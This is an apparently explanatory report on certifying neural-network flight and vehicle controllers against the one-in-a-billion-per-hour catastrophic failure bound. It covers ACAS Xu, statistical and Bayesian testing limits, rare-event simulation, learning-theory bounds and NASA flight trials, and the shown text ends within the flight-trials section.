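# Can neural networks be admitted to safety-critical control under a one-in-a-billion failure bound?

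## The one-in-a-billion bound and the argument against neural networks

A control system is safety-critical when its failure can kill people, as with airliner flight controls or railway signalling. Regulators admit such systems to service only after their makers have shown that the worst failures will be extremely rare. In civil aviation, the usual limit for a failure that would destroy the aircraft is one per billion flight hours (10^-9 per hour). Engineers have begun to steer cars and drones with neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to examples rather than from hand-written rules. A regulator could trust a network with the most critical functions only if its makers had good enough evidence of its safety, and one well-known argument holds that they cannot produce such evidence.

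### Where the figure comes from

For large aircraft, the governing rule is 25.1309, which is nearly identical in the American and European codes. The European version, which appears in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), requires that any catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single failure. A failure condition is a harmful state of the whole aircraft, such as loss of control, resulting from one or more failures or errors. It is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. "Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the condition to occur in the entire operating life of all aircraft of the type.

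The number came from British officials working on Concorde in the 1960s, according to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance that the US Federal Aviation Administration issues for the same rule. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, and estimated roughly that a tenth of those accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems. A new aircraft ought to do no worse, so all its systems together could cause at most one such accident in ten million hours. Adding up every hazard on the aircraft to check that total proved onerous. The officials therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

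10^-6 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10^-9 per flight hour.

EASA's guidance describes the last step as "assumed, arbitrarily". The FAA adopted the scheme in 1982 and has kept the values since because it considers the safety achieved in service acceptable. It warns that the values are not targets for the accident rate, and that a calculated 10^-9 does not satisfy the rule if experience indicates that the condition can occur. The FAA can accept a calculated result within a factor of three of these values.

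The rate is a fleet average, calculated by dividing the number of times the condition is expected to occur over the life of all aircraft of the type by the total hours they will fly. A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for thirty years accumulate 90 million hours. A failure condition exactly at the bound would have about a 9 per cent chance of occurring at least once in that time. Less severe conditions may occur more often, up to 10^-7 per hour for a "hazardous" condition, which may kill a few people, and 10^-5 per hour for a "major" one, which significantly reduces safety margins.

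### What the bound covers

The bound applies to a state of the whole aircraft, so a component may fail far more often than once in a billion hours if something else catches the failure. Suppose a computer issues a dangerous command once in 100,000 hours, and an independent monitor misses one such command in 10,000. Dangerous commands then get through at a rate of 10^-5 × 10^-4 = 10^-9 per hour, or once in a billion hours.

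The multiplication is valid only if the two parts fail independently. The FAA treats failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent, and no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable (there are narrow exceptions for failures that no experienced engineer would expect ever to happen). A second copy of the same network does not protect against a mistake in the network, since both copies compute the same wrong command from the same input. EASA sets a further limit for catastrophes that take two failures, one of which might go undetected for more than one flight. Once the hidden failure is present, the probability of catastrophe must still be no more than about 10^-5 per hour. If the hidden failure were a failed monitor, the network alone would have to meet that limit.

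Such a rate is difficult to apply to software. Failure-rate calculations were developed for parts that wear out or break at random, whereas software fails systematically, with the same flaw acting every time the triggering circumstances return. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does little to uncover the design flaws behind systematic ones, and that machine-learned models inherit these limits and add their own. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists adapting probabilistic safety assessment to such models as an open challenge. For design errors, the FAA relies mostly on development assurance, a programme of planned reviews and tests whose rigour rises with the severity of the possible failure.

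A failure rate can still be clearly defined for a network as the rate at which it encounters, in operation, situations where its commands lead to catastrophe. This rate depends on both the network and its surroundings. It may change a great deal when a drone moves from empty desert to a busy approach path, even though the network's weights stay the same.

Other industries use similar figures but apply them to different things. For railways, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) sets a limit of 10^-9 per operating hour for the failure of a function that could lead directly to a catastrophic accident. It permits a laxer target where barriers outside the system keep overall safety the same. IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety electronics, has four integrity levels. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Chapter 2. Concepts and Requirements* lists the permitted failure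 rates for each. The car industry's ISO 26262 derives from IEC 61508. In Compliance Magazine's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (2016) gives the ISO 26262 targets, and *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the same value for the highest level, expressed as ten faults per billion hours.

| Sector and rule | Highest allowed rate per hour | What the figure covers |
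|---|---|---|
| Large aircraft, rule 25.1309 | about 10^-9 | Each catastrophic failure condition of the whole aircraft; development assurance deals with design errors |
| Railways, Regulation 2015/1136 | 10^-9 | Failure of an electronic function that leads directly to catastrophe; prescribed processes deal with systematic faults |
| Industry, IEC 61508, highest level (SIL 4) | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | Random hardware failures only |
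| Cars, ISO 26262, highest level (ASIL D) | 10^-8 | Random hardware failures only |

A carmaker can therefore meet the numerical target of ISO 26262 without estimating a failure rate for its software, including any neural network. Aviation and rail include more of the system in their numerical targets, but their safety arguments for software also rely on the development process.

### What a network does in a control loop

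The networks at issue here are simple. The input is a list of numbers describing the situation. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each sum, and replaces any negative result with zero. In symbols, a layer with weights W and constants b turns its input x into max(0, Wx + b). In the final layer, negative results are kept, and the resulting numbers are the network's output. To train the network, engineers compare its outputs with the desired outputs for a large set of examples and adjust the weights a little at a time to reduce the average error. They then freeze the weights, so the network does not keep learning in flight, and the same input always yields the same output.

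A controller runs the network repeatedly in a control loop, sensing the vehicle's state, computing a command, acting on it, and sensing the result. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) describes the timing of this loop. The vehicle moves continuously, while the controller works in fixed periods. The controller samples the state at the start of each period and computes a command during that period. The command takes effect when the next period begins and holds until that one ends, so the vehicle is always acting on a reading between one and two periods old.

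Calculating the rate of catastrophes from the network's share of wrong outputs requires a model of how the vehicle moves. A wrong command may do no harm because a better one replaces it a second later, or it may carry the vehicle into a region where the network errs again and again. Bad decisions are therefore neither always fatal nor independent. If they were both, a controller with a period of one second, which makes 3,600 decisions an hour, would meet the bound only if fewer than three in ten trillion decisions were bad.

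People often call neural networks opaque. Anyone with the file can read every weight and, with patience, recompute any output by hand, but they cannot connect individual weights to the requirements. In conventional code, a reviewer can find the lines that implement a requirement, such as "never turn towards an intruder on the left at close range", or identify which requirement a given line serves. No single weight in a network implements that requirement. Many weights contribute to the behaviour, and nearly all of them also contribute to everything else the network does.

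Clavière and colleagues describe how this upsets normal aviation practice, in which engineers refine the requirements on the aircraft into a complete and correct specification for each item and then verify the item against it. They find that engineers usually define what they want from a network only through a set of examples, which give the right answer for some inputs but not others. Even where a complete specification exists, training does not guarantee that the network conforms to it. They add that it may be infeasible to verify that a network behaves exactly as expected, "precisely because it does not" behave that way.

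### The running example: ACAS Xu

Much of the research on these questions uses a single system. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for drones, which the standards group RTCA SC-147 developed and which flew successfully on NASA's Ikhana drone in 2014. It watches one other aircraft, the intruder, and issues one of five horizontal advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one 3 degrees. The choice depends on seven variables:

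- the distance to the intruder;
- the direction of the intruder, measured from the drone's own heading;
- the intruder's heading relative to the drone's;
- the drone's speed;
- the intruder's speed;
- the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation;
- the previous advisory.

The system makes its decisions using lookup tables, which hold an answer for each point on a grid of possible states. To fill them, the designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities and each outcome has a numerical penalty. A computer then works backwards through the model to find the expected penalty for every advisory in every grid state. In flight, the system rounds the measured state to the nearest grid point, looks up the penalties for the five advisories and issues the one with the lowest penalty. *Compressing ACAS-Xu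 Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes a grid with 41 distances, 39 values for each of the two angles, 12 for each speed and 10 for the time. Each table therefore covers 89.8 million states, and there are five tables, one for each previous advisory.

Tables of this size are hard to fit in the memory of a small aircraft. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Julian, Lopez and colleagues, started from a version with 120 million states. The optimisation had produced hundreds of gigabytes of data, and more than 2 gigabytes remained even after the designers thinned the grid by a factor of 180. The researchers replaced the table with one large neural network of about 600,000 parameters, which reduced the memory needed by a factor of a thousand.

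When Julian and colleagues trained the network to minimise the ordinary squared error in the costs, it matched the table's choice in only 72 to 74 per cent of the states that called for a turn. The best and second-best advisories often differ very little in cost, so a small error can reverse their order. Penalising such errors more heavily raised the figure to between 90 and 94 per cent. Despite the remaining disagreements, the network did better on average than the table in 1.5 million simulated encounters, on the safety and operational measures the researchers used, perhaps because it smoothed away the jagged edges that the grid had introduced. The researchers nonetheless acknowledged "significant certification concerns" about using a network at all.

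The version used in later research has 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine intervals of the time to loss of vertical separation. The remaining five variables are the inputs to each network. Each network has six hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 50 units each, and five outputs, one score per advisory. That makes 13,305 weights and constants per network and just under 600,000 for the set. At four bytes apiece they take up 2.4 megabytes, consistent with the figure of about 3 megabytes that Clavière and colleagues report. At each step, ordinary logic uses the previous advisory and the time to loss of vertical separation to choose which network to run. A safety case has to cover this switching logic as well as the networks.

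ACAS Xu's networks are unusually well specified, which helps the verifier. The tables give the desired advisory at every grid point, whereas a network that steers a car by camera has a far less complete specification.

### The argument

The case against admitting networks to the most critical functions can be set out in five premises.

1. **The bound applies.** The network performs a function whose failure would be catastrophic, so the resulting failure condition may occur no more than once in a billion hours.
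2. **Inspection is uninformative.** Reading the weights does not tell a reviewer how the network will behave on inputs that nobody has tried.
3. **Sampling cannot reach the bound.** No practicable amount of testing or operation can show that failures are as rare as 10^-9 per hour.
4. **Only full coverage or proof remains.** The makers must check the network on every possible input, or prove mathematically that its behaviour is acceptable on all of them.
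5. **Both are infeasible** for systems of realistic size.

Regulators therefore cannot admit a network to such a function. People who work on the problem, not only sceptics, accept much of this argument. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Verification of Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Lookup Tables* that neural approximations "cannot be certified for use on aircraft" without exhaustive verification of their safety, which is close to the fourth premise. They rejected the fifth, at least as a reason to give up, and analysed selected encounters with the networks in the loop.

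Whether the bound applies to the network itself depends on the design around it. A network with sole authority over the control surfaces would face the full figure and, besides, the ban on catastrophic single failures. ACAS Xu is in an easier position, since a bad advisory can cause a collision only when another aircraft is already close. For systems that protect against an outside event, the FAA's guidance takes account of the probability of the event as well as that of the failure. (Rule 25.1309 itself is for large aeroplanes; the drone literature borrows the figure as a standard of comparison.)

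One objection to the premise about inspection is that it would also rule out complex conventional software, which already flies. Nobody can read a million lines of flight software and foresee everything it will do. The FAA regards direct inspection and exhaustive testing as methods for simple systems, and concedes that exhaustive testing may be impossible or impractical for complex ones. A defender of the argument can answer that complex software is allowed to fly because of development assurance, which depends on tracing requirements into the code and back, and that requirements cannot be traced this way through a neural network. The dispute then depends on whether some other discipline, applied to the training data and the trained network, could replace tracing.

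Sampling a billion hours of operation would take one system about 114,000 years. A fleet can share the hours, and a simulator can run faster than real time, but the sample must also resemble the conditions the network will meet. A sample is most likely to miss rare and dangerous situations.

The conclusion that only full coverage or proof would suffice assumes that one kind of evidence must establish the whole bound. If a trusted backup can take over when the network errs, testing might only need to show that the network's failure rate is moderately low, and the safety case could rely on the backup for the rest. The argument needs a reason to think that such combinations also fall short of the bound, for instance because the backup could not recognise the network's mistakes in time.

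Whether testing every input is feasible depends on what counts as an input. Five 32-bit numbers allow up to 2^160 combinations, more than 10^48, and a machine checking a billion per second would need over 10^31 years. The ACAS Xu grid has only about 449 million states across its five tables, which a computer checking a million per second would get through in under eight minutes. But the drone also encounters states between the grid points, and a network that agrees with the table at two neighbouring points may behave differently between them.

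A proof can cover the space in between, but finding one can be slow. Clavière and colleagues note that checking even local properties of such networks is NP-complete, so the time every known method needs can, in the worst case, grow extremely fast with the size of the network. Methods that approximate the network are faster and never approve a false property, but they sometimes fail to confirm a true one. The 45 ACAS Xu networks are tiny by the standards of modern machine learning, yet Clavière and colleagues observed in 2020 that there was still no proof that the system would prevent a collision from every starting position.

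## Statistical testing: how many trials the bound demands

Before the present interest in neural networks, Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that sampling cannot show that conventional software meets the bound. Their calculation does not depend on how engineers made the program. They treated it as a black box, where a tester supplies inputs and checks outputs without looking inside. This approach suits a neural network because a reviewer can learn so little from its weights.

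### From one input to a whole flight

Let p be the probability that the program fails on any one input. Assume that p stays constant and that failures on different inputs are independent. The program handles one input correctly with probability 1 − p, and n inputs in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If it receives K inputs an hour, it receives Kt of them in t hours, and the probability of at least one failure in that time is

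P(t) = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt).

When p is tiny, this is very nearly Kt × p. Butler and Finelli took a requirement of 10^-9 for a ten-hour mission and a program that receives ten inputs a second, which is at the slow end for digital flight control. Ten hours contain 360,000 inputs, so

p = 10^-9 / 360,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10^-15.

The program may fail on about three inputs in a quadrillion.

A system that only just meets this requirement fails once every 10^10 hours on average. To measure its failure rate directly, engineers must run it until it fails at least once. They can shorten the wait by running several copies in parallel.

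| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even after such a wait, a single failure leaves the failure rate very uncertain. Butler and Finelli remark that the cost of these systems rarely allows more than ten copies. Their requirement of 10^-9 over ten hours equals 10^-10 per hour, which is ten times stricter than the aviation bound. At 10^-9 per hour, the tests would take a tenth as long, but ten thousand copies would still need eleven years.

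In a control loop, bad decisions are not independent and tend to cluster. Testers can avoid much of this problem by counting hours, flights or encounters instead of single inputs.

### Why fixing faults does not shorten the wait

When a program fails in testing, engineers normally fix the fault and test again, and failures become rarer. Reliability growth models extrapolate that trend to predict how reliable the latest version is. Butler and Finelli tried such a model on data that Nagel and Skrivan had collected from six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug was removed to 0.0008 after the sixth. A straight line fitted the logarithms of these probabilities fairly well, with the probability falling by a factor of about four each time a bug was removed.

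On that line, the program would reach 2.8 × 10^-15 once its engineers had removed 23 bugs. But they can remove a bug only after it has caused a failure, and the 23rd would do so about once in 10^14 inputs. At ten inputs a second, finding that one bug would take 340,000 years. Estimates for the six programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, and they all assume that the line continues for many orders of magnitude beyond any data. Voting among separately written versions of the program does not solve the problem, because their joint failures are just as hard to measure.

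Networks are less suited to this approach than conventional programs are. Engineers correct a network by retraining it, which shifts many weights at once and can change the output on inputs that the old network handled well. Strictly, the failure-free record applies only to the old network.

### Testing with no failures at all

A tester can show that the failure rate is below some limit without waiting for a failure. If the true rate is λ per hour, the probability of N hours without failure is e^(−λN). This is less than 5 per cent when λN exceeds 3.0, so a system with a rate above 3/N would probably have failed by then. After N failure-free hours, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/N, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For 99 per cent confidence the limit is 4.6/N.

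*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists the requirements for the industrial standard IEC 61508. Demonstrating a limit of 10^-5 failures per hour at 95 per cent confidence takes 300,000 failure-free hours, and 10^-8 takes 300 million. The aviation bound of 10^-9 takes 3 billion. A fleet of a thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years to accumulate those hours, and one failure attributable to the software would end the failure-free record.

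### Testing faster than real time

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception. If a single test takes R hours of computing, the expected time to the first failure is

R × Kt / P,

where P is the permitted probability of failure over t hours. A system that receives few inputs has a small K, and a fast computer makes R small. With a tenth of a second per test and their requirement of 10^-9 for ten hours, a system that receives one input an hour would need 32 years of testing. A system with one input a day would need 16 months, and one with an input a month only 16 days. They saw little use for the exception, because flight controls receive at least ten inputs a second and slower systems usually do more computing per input.

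That objection is weaker for small networks on modern hardware, where computing time alone does not put the bound out of reach. A desktop processor can plausibly evaluate an ACAS Xu network ten million times a second. A controller that makes one decision a second makes about 10^13 decisions in 3 billion hours, which the processor could evaluate in under two weeks. Simulating the motion of the two aircraft would add to the work, but not by a factor of thousands. Each run is also easy to judge, since the computer only has to check how close the aircraft came.

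The harder problem is that simulated hours must resemble real ones. According to Ladkin and Littlewood, the mathematics behind the rule of three applies only if the testers detect every failure and future inputs have the same distribution as the test inputs: "Not merely similar; but identical." They give the example of a program that stops doing its critical job when a particular combination of inputs switches on a hidden maintenance mode. If that combination never occurs in the old records but occasionally occurs in the new application, the program will occasionally fail, even though the two sets of inputs are otherwise identical. In another of their examples, a developer had assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS, but the software soon stopped working properly after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

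At a bound of 10^-9 per hour, even very small mismatches between simulation and real flight matter. If a sensor fault occurs in one flight hour in a million and makes the network cause a catastrophe in one in a hundred of those hours, it contributes 10^-8 catastrophes per hour, ten times the bound. A simulator that omitted the fault would never show these catastrophes, however long it ran.

### How much the prior evidence has to carry

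The rule of three uses only the test record. An assessor usually knows more, such as how carefully the team worked or how similar systems have performed, and Bayesian statistics lets the assessor include this knowledge. The assessor states a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before testing, and then updates it with the test results.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) applies this method to very high reliability. In its simplest form, the assessor starts with no preference among failure rates. After t hours without failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is then t/(t + s). A system that has run for 100,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of surviving another 100,000, and about a one in ten thousand chance of surviving another billion. An assessor can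 reach a better figure only by starting from a more favourable prior, and must justify that prior with evidence other than the test.

Few assessors could defend a complete prior distribution. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a version of *conservative Bayesian inference*, which asks for much less. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some design goal ε. Many priors fit that statement, and the method picks out the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. In the case with no failures, it puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above the bound b, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one. After n failure-free hours, the confidence that the rate is within the bound is at least

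θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

The researchers used driverless cars as their example and counted miles instead of hours. The bound was the human rate of 1.09 fatal events per hundred million miles, and the design goal was a hundredth of that rate. Under the classical calculation, the cars must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to give 95 per cent confidence that they meet the bound. An assessor who is already 90 per cent sure that the cars meet the design goal needs only 69 million miles, while one who is 10 per cent sure needs 476 million.

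The same formula can be applied to aviation, with a bound of 10^-9 per hour and a design goal of 10^-11.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 10^-11 | Failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence in 10^-9 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 billion |
| 50% | 3.0 billion |
| 90% | 750 million |
| 94% | 190 million |
| 95% | none |

A test programme of 100,000 hours, which is long by industrial standards, would raise a prior confidence of 90 per cent by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, so nearly all the confidence has to come from other sources. Zhao and colleagues point out that no amount of testing can support a claim stricter than the design goal, because the stated prior belief gives no reason to expect a failure rate lower than that goal.

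One possible source is a belief that the software contains no dangerous faults at all. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, write the probability of surviving n flights as

q + (1 − q)(1 − f)^n,

where q is the probability that the software is fault-free and f is its probability of failure per flight if it is not. The second term shrinks as flights accumulate, but q does not. An assessor who can justify 99 per cent confidence in fault-freeness has at least 99 per cent confidence in the whole life of the fleet, even though flight tests before certification may cover only about a thousand flights out of a possible 10^8 or 10^9. For conventional software, the three authors suggest that this is how certification already works, with q coming from the rigour of development. A network's makers would need some other basis for q, such as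 a proof. Zhao and colleagues look instead to a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which engineers can verify by established methods.

The statistical results are also fragile. They usually assume that successes and failures are independent, but *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier work showing that even small departures from independence can change the conclusions a great deal. A sparse record can also mislead. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor in a driverless car that can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm, and examines how many further correct decisions would restore an assessor's confidence after one failure.

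A finite number of trials is enough if the log does not record which kind of failure occurred, but no number is enough if it does and the assessor can assume only that the total failure rate is above zero. A good monitor might almost never fail in that way, so the failure is strong evidence that this monitor is not a good one. A finite number is enough again if the assessor can also justify a minimum rate for each kind of failure. Leaving out the kind of failure had therefore made the claim too optimistic, even though the analysis was meant to be cautious.

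Evidence also loses much of its value when conditions change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) considered a car moving from winter to summer driving in the same city. For an assessor who was 90 per cent sure that summer was no more dangerous, a thousand failure-free winter scenarios were worth about 120 summer ones, and the value of further winter driving levelled off. The target was one failure per thousand scenarios, far looser than aviation's limit for catastrophic failures. The same difficulty arises when engineers retrain a network. Zhao and colleagues found that, after 69 million safe miles with an old version, an assessor who was 99 per cent sure that the new one was no worse would still need another 19 million. An assessor who was only 80 per cent sure would need 170 million, more than the old version had needed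 from scratch, because the assessor had no separate reason to believe that the new version met the design goal.

### Trying every input

A tester who tries every possible input doesn't need to know how likely each one is, and for some software this is practical. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes an automated test at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory of a control algorithm already in service. The equipment ran 320 tests a second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core machine could test every combination of three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags, about 134 million cases, within a day.

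The same machine could compare a network with one ACAS Xu table at all 90 million grid points in two and a half hours. Most of the time in Ashmore's tests was spent checking whether each answer was right. The algorithm alone could run about a million times a second per core, some 3,000 times faster than the full test. With ACAS Xu, the right answer can be read directly from the table.

Trying all 2^160 combinations of the network's five inputs remains hopeless, but engineers could reduce the number by rounding the inputs before they reach the network. With 8 bits per input, there would be 2^40 combinations, or about a trillion. A processor that evaluates ten million a second would finish one network in about 30 hours and all 45 in two months. At 12 bits per input, each network would take more than 3,000 years. Testing every combination at 8 bits would tell the makers the exact command for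 every input the network could receive. They would still need a rule for judging the commands between the table's grid points, and they would have to allow for the rounding, since the intruder's true position could differ a little from the rounded one.

A network that takes camera images as input cannot be tested exhaustively. A grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10^1888 possible values. Even an 8 by 8 image in black and white has 2^64, and testing them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. Most of these images are noise that no camera would record, but nobody knows how to list the ones a camera might record.

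Even a full list of commands doesn't show how the vehicle will respond to them. Ashmore suggests that testers could sometimes try every one of the most important inputs. If a monitor must shut a machine down under certain conditions, and only a few million inputs meet those conditions, they can test them all. Passing this test would show that the monitor never misses a dangerous input, but not how often it shuts the machine down unnecessarily.

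### Simulating rare failures

Where there are too many cases to try, testers can make the simulator produce more of the dangerous ones. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that with plain sampling, often called Monte Carlo simulation, the number of runs needed for a given relative accuracy grows in inverse proportion to the probability of failure. An estimate accurate to about 10 per cent needs roughly 100 divided by that probability, so a failure that occurs in one run in a billion would take 100 billion runs to estimate.

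With importance sampling, the simulator generates dangerous situations more often than they occur in reality, and the tester scales down each failure to compensate. If a certain kind of encounter makes up one in a million real encounters but half of the simulated ones, each failure in such an encounter counts as 2 × 10^-6 of a failure. The corrected average is right in the long run, and the tester needs far fewer runs if the simulator favours the right situations. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a survey, describes how researchers use the technique with statistical models of how aircraft meet. It notes that a good sampling distribution can be hard to find, and describes a procedure that adapts the distribution over several rounds using the failures found so far.

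*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied adaptive importance sampling to a complete driving system with learned perception and control. On a simulated motorway, this was 2 to 20 times faster than plain sampling, a saving that would reduce 100 billion runs to 5 billion at best. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) used a learned transformation of the simulator's random inputs to make failures easier to find, and tested it on simulated car racing and on a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground.

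Importance sampling can miss a whole class of failures. If the sampling distribution almost never produces some dangerous situation, the tester usually sees no failures of that kind and reports a rate that is too low. When one does appear, its importance weight is so large that the estimate becomes too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes this problem in tests of how often language models produce harmful text. Learned controllers seem especially vulnerable, since nobody can tell from a network's weights how many separate failure regions it has or where they are.

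A known safeguard is to keep drawing some of the samples from the ordinary distribution, so that no weight can become too large. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses it to derive a high-confidence upper limit on the probability of failure. However, only the runs drawn from the ordinary distribution can be relied on to reach a region that the search has missed. If they make up a tenth of the total, the tester would need 30 billion runs to rule out a missed region of probability 10^-9, ten times as many as with plain sampling.

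Multilevel splitting approaches a rare failure in stages. The tester picks a score that falls as danger grows, such as the smallest distance between two cars during a run, and a series of thresholds that end in a collision. In *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024), which tests a driving controller, each stage begins with a fixed number of simulated trajectories. The computer discards those that stay above the next threshold. It replaces them with copies of the survivors and runs each copy again from a point part of the way through, so that the copies diverge. The probability of failure is the product of the fractions that survive each stage, a formula set out in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020):

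P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 given level 1) × … × P(failure given the last level).

Nine stages, each with a survival rate of one in ten, give a probability of 10^-9. In the ideal case where the copies behave independently, running 10,000 trajectories at each stage, or 90,000 in total, estimates that probability to within about 9 per cent. Plain sampling would need more than 100 billion runs for the same accuracy.

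Splitting reduces the number of trajectories needed only if the score changes as a run approaches failure. A controller that drifts steadily towards another car passes through every threshold on the way. But a network may have a small region of inputs where its command is suddenly wrong, and the runs that come near it may look normal. The early stages then don't favour those runs, and the computer may discard the trajectories that would have led to the failure. The method still converges on the right answer as the number of trajectories grows, but in such a case it may need about as many as plain sampling. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) also applies splitting to networks by themselves, computing the score from the network's output.

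Published accuracy tests mostly stop well short of one in a billion. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports accurate results in numerical examples for failure probabilities from 10^-2 down to 10^-5. That may be enough for a system that matters only in rare situations. If a drone meets another aircraft on a collision course once in 10,000 flight hours, its avoidance system can fail in one such encounter in 100,000 and still meet 10^-9 per hour. By the rule of three, 300,000 simulated encounters without a collision would support that failure rate, even with plain sampling. Julian and colleagues simulated 1.5 million encounters for their ACAS Xu network, which would have been more than enough if none had ended in a collision. The claim would then depend on how often encounters occur and whether the simulated ones were realistic.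 Rare-event methods reduce the number of runs, but they estimate the failure rate in the simulator, so any error in how often it produces dangerous situations carries over into the estimate.

### Bounds from learning theory

Learning theory offers a way to draw conclusions from the training examples themselves. Training picks the network that does best on its examples, so its performance on them is flattering. A *generalisation bound* limits how much worse the network can be on new examples from the same source. One of the simplest covers a network that made no errors on n examples drawn at random. With 95 per cent confidence, its error rate on new examples is at most

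(ln M + 3) / n,

where M is the number of different networks that training could have produced. The 3 is the same as in the rule of three. The term ln M is the price of having chosen the network after seeing the data.

The ln M term is very large for a network of realistic size. An ACAS Xu network has 13,305 weights and constants, which at 32 bits each make ln M about 295,000. For one value of the time to loss of vertical separation, the table has about nine million grid points. Even if those points were random samples from flight and the network matched the table at all of them, the bound would guarantee only an error rate of at most 3.3 per cent on new inputs. Guaranteeing a rate of 10^-9 per hour at one decision a second would take 10^18 examples. Testing on examples not used in training avoids the ln M term and reduces the number needed to about 10^13.

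More refined bounds replace ln M with something smaller, but none that holds for every possible distribution of inputs can do much better than 3/n. A region of failure with a probability below 3/n has more than a 5 per cent chance of containing none of the n examples, in which case it goes undetected. The bound is worse still for a network that makes errors on its examples, as the large ACAS Xu network of Julian and colleagues does, because it cannot fall below the observed error rate. Many of that network's disagreements with the table may have been harmless, but a bound on disagreement does not distinguish them from the dangerous ones.

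Generalisation bounds therefore cannot certify a network to 10^-9, though they may support a more modest figure within a larger safety case. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software, explored that use in two projects between 2019 and 2021. The first project used a camera-based landing guidance system as its example, and the second used a system that detects other aircraft. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, explain that the safety assessment would use the bounds together with runtime monitoring and filters that combine results over time. They caution that comparing several models on the same test data can invalidate a bound, and that the bound must still hold after the network is converted to run on the aircraft's hardware.

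Three camera frames taken within a second show the same aircraft against the same cloud, so a network that misses the aircraft in one frame will probably miss it in the next. Combining the three results therefore cannot be assumed to turn a miss rate of one in a thousand per frame into one in a billion, which would require the misses to be independent. The guarantee for single frames does not indicate how strongly misses are correlated. It also applies only to inputs from the same distribution as the test data, which is why Cima and colleagues treat an in-flight check for unfamiliar inputs as an essential precondition. Such a check can detect a picture unlike any in the data, but it is less able to detect that familiar but difficult pictures have become more common. To detect that, engineers would need to compare many flights.

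## Operating records: flight trials, driverless cars and robots

Unlike simulated tests, real operation leaves no doubt that the conditions were realistic, but it accumulates hours slowly. Learned controllers have flown research aircraft in short campaigns and driven cars for hundreds of millions of miles. The rule of three gives the failure rate that each record can support.

### Trials in two fighters

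NASA tried neural networks in the flight controls of a heavily modified F-15, hoping to make aircraft that could adapt to damage. *Flight Test of an Intelligent Flight-Control System* describes the first design, in which the network estimated how the aircraft would respond to disturbances and to its control surfaces. A conventional control law issued the commands and used these estimates to set its gains, the factors that turn an error in the aircraft's motion into a movement of the surfaces.

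A later design adapted the controls more directly. In 2006 NASA let a network inside a conventional controller keep learning in flight while the flight control system simulated failures such as a tail surface frozen in place. Pilots flew in formation with the network on and with it off to compare the handling. NASA had planned to test the software on the ground first and to fly it only within a limited range of flight conditions. The early flights showed that the approach could improve performance, and Burken, Hanson and colleagues later refined it in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*.

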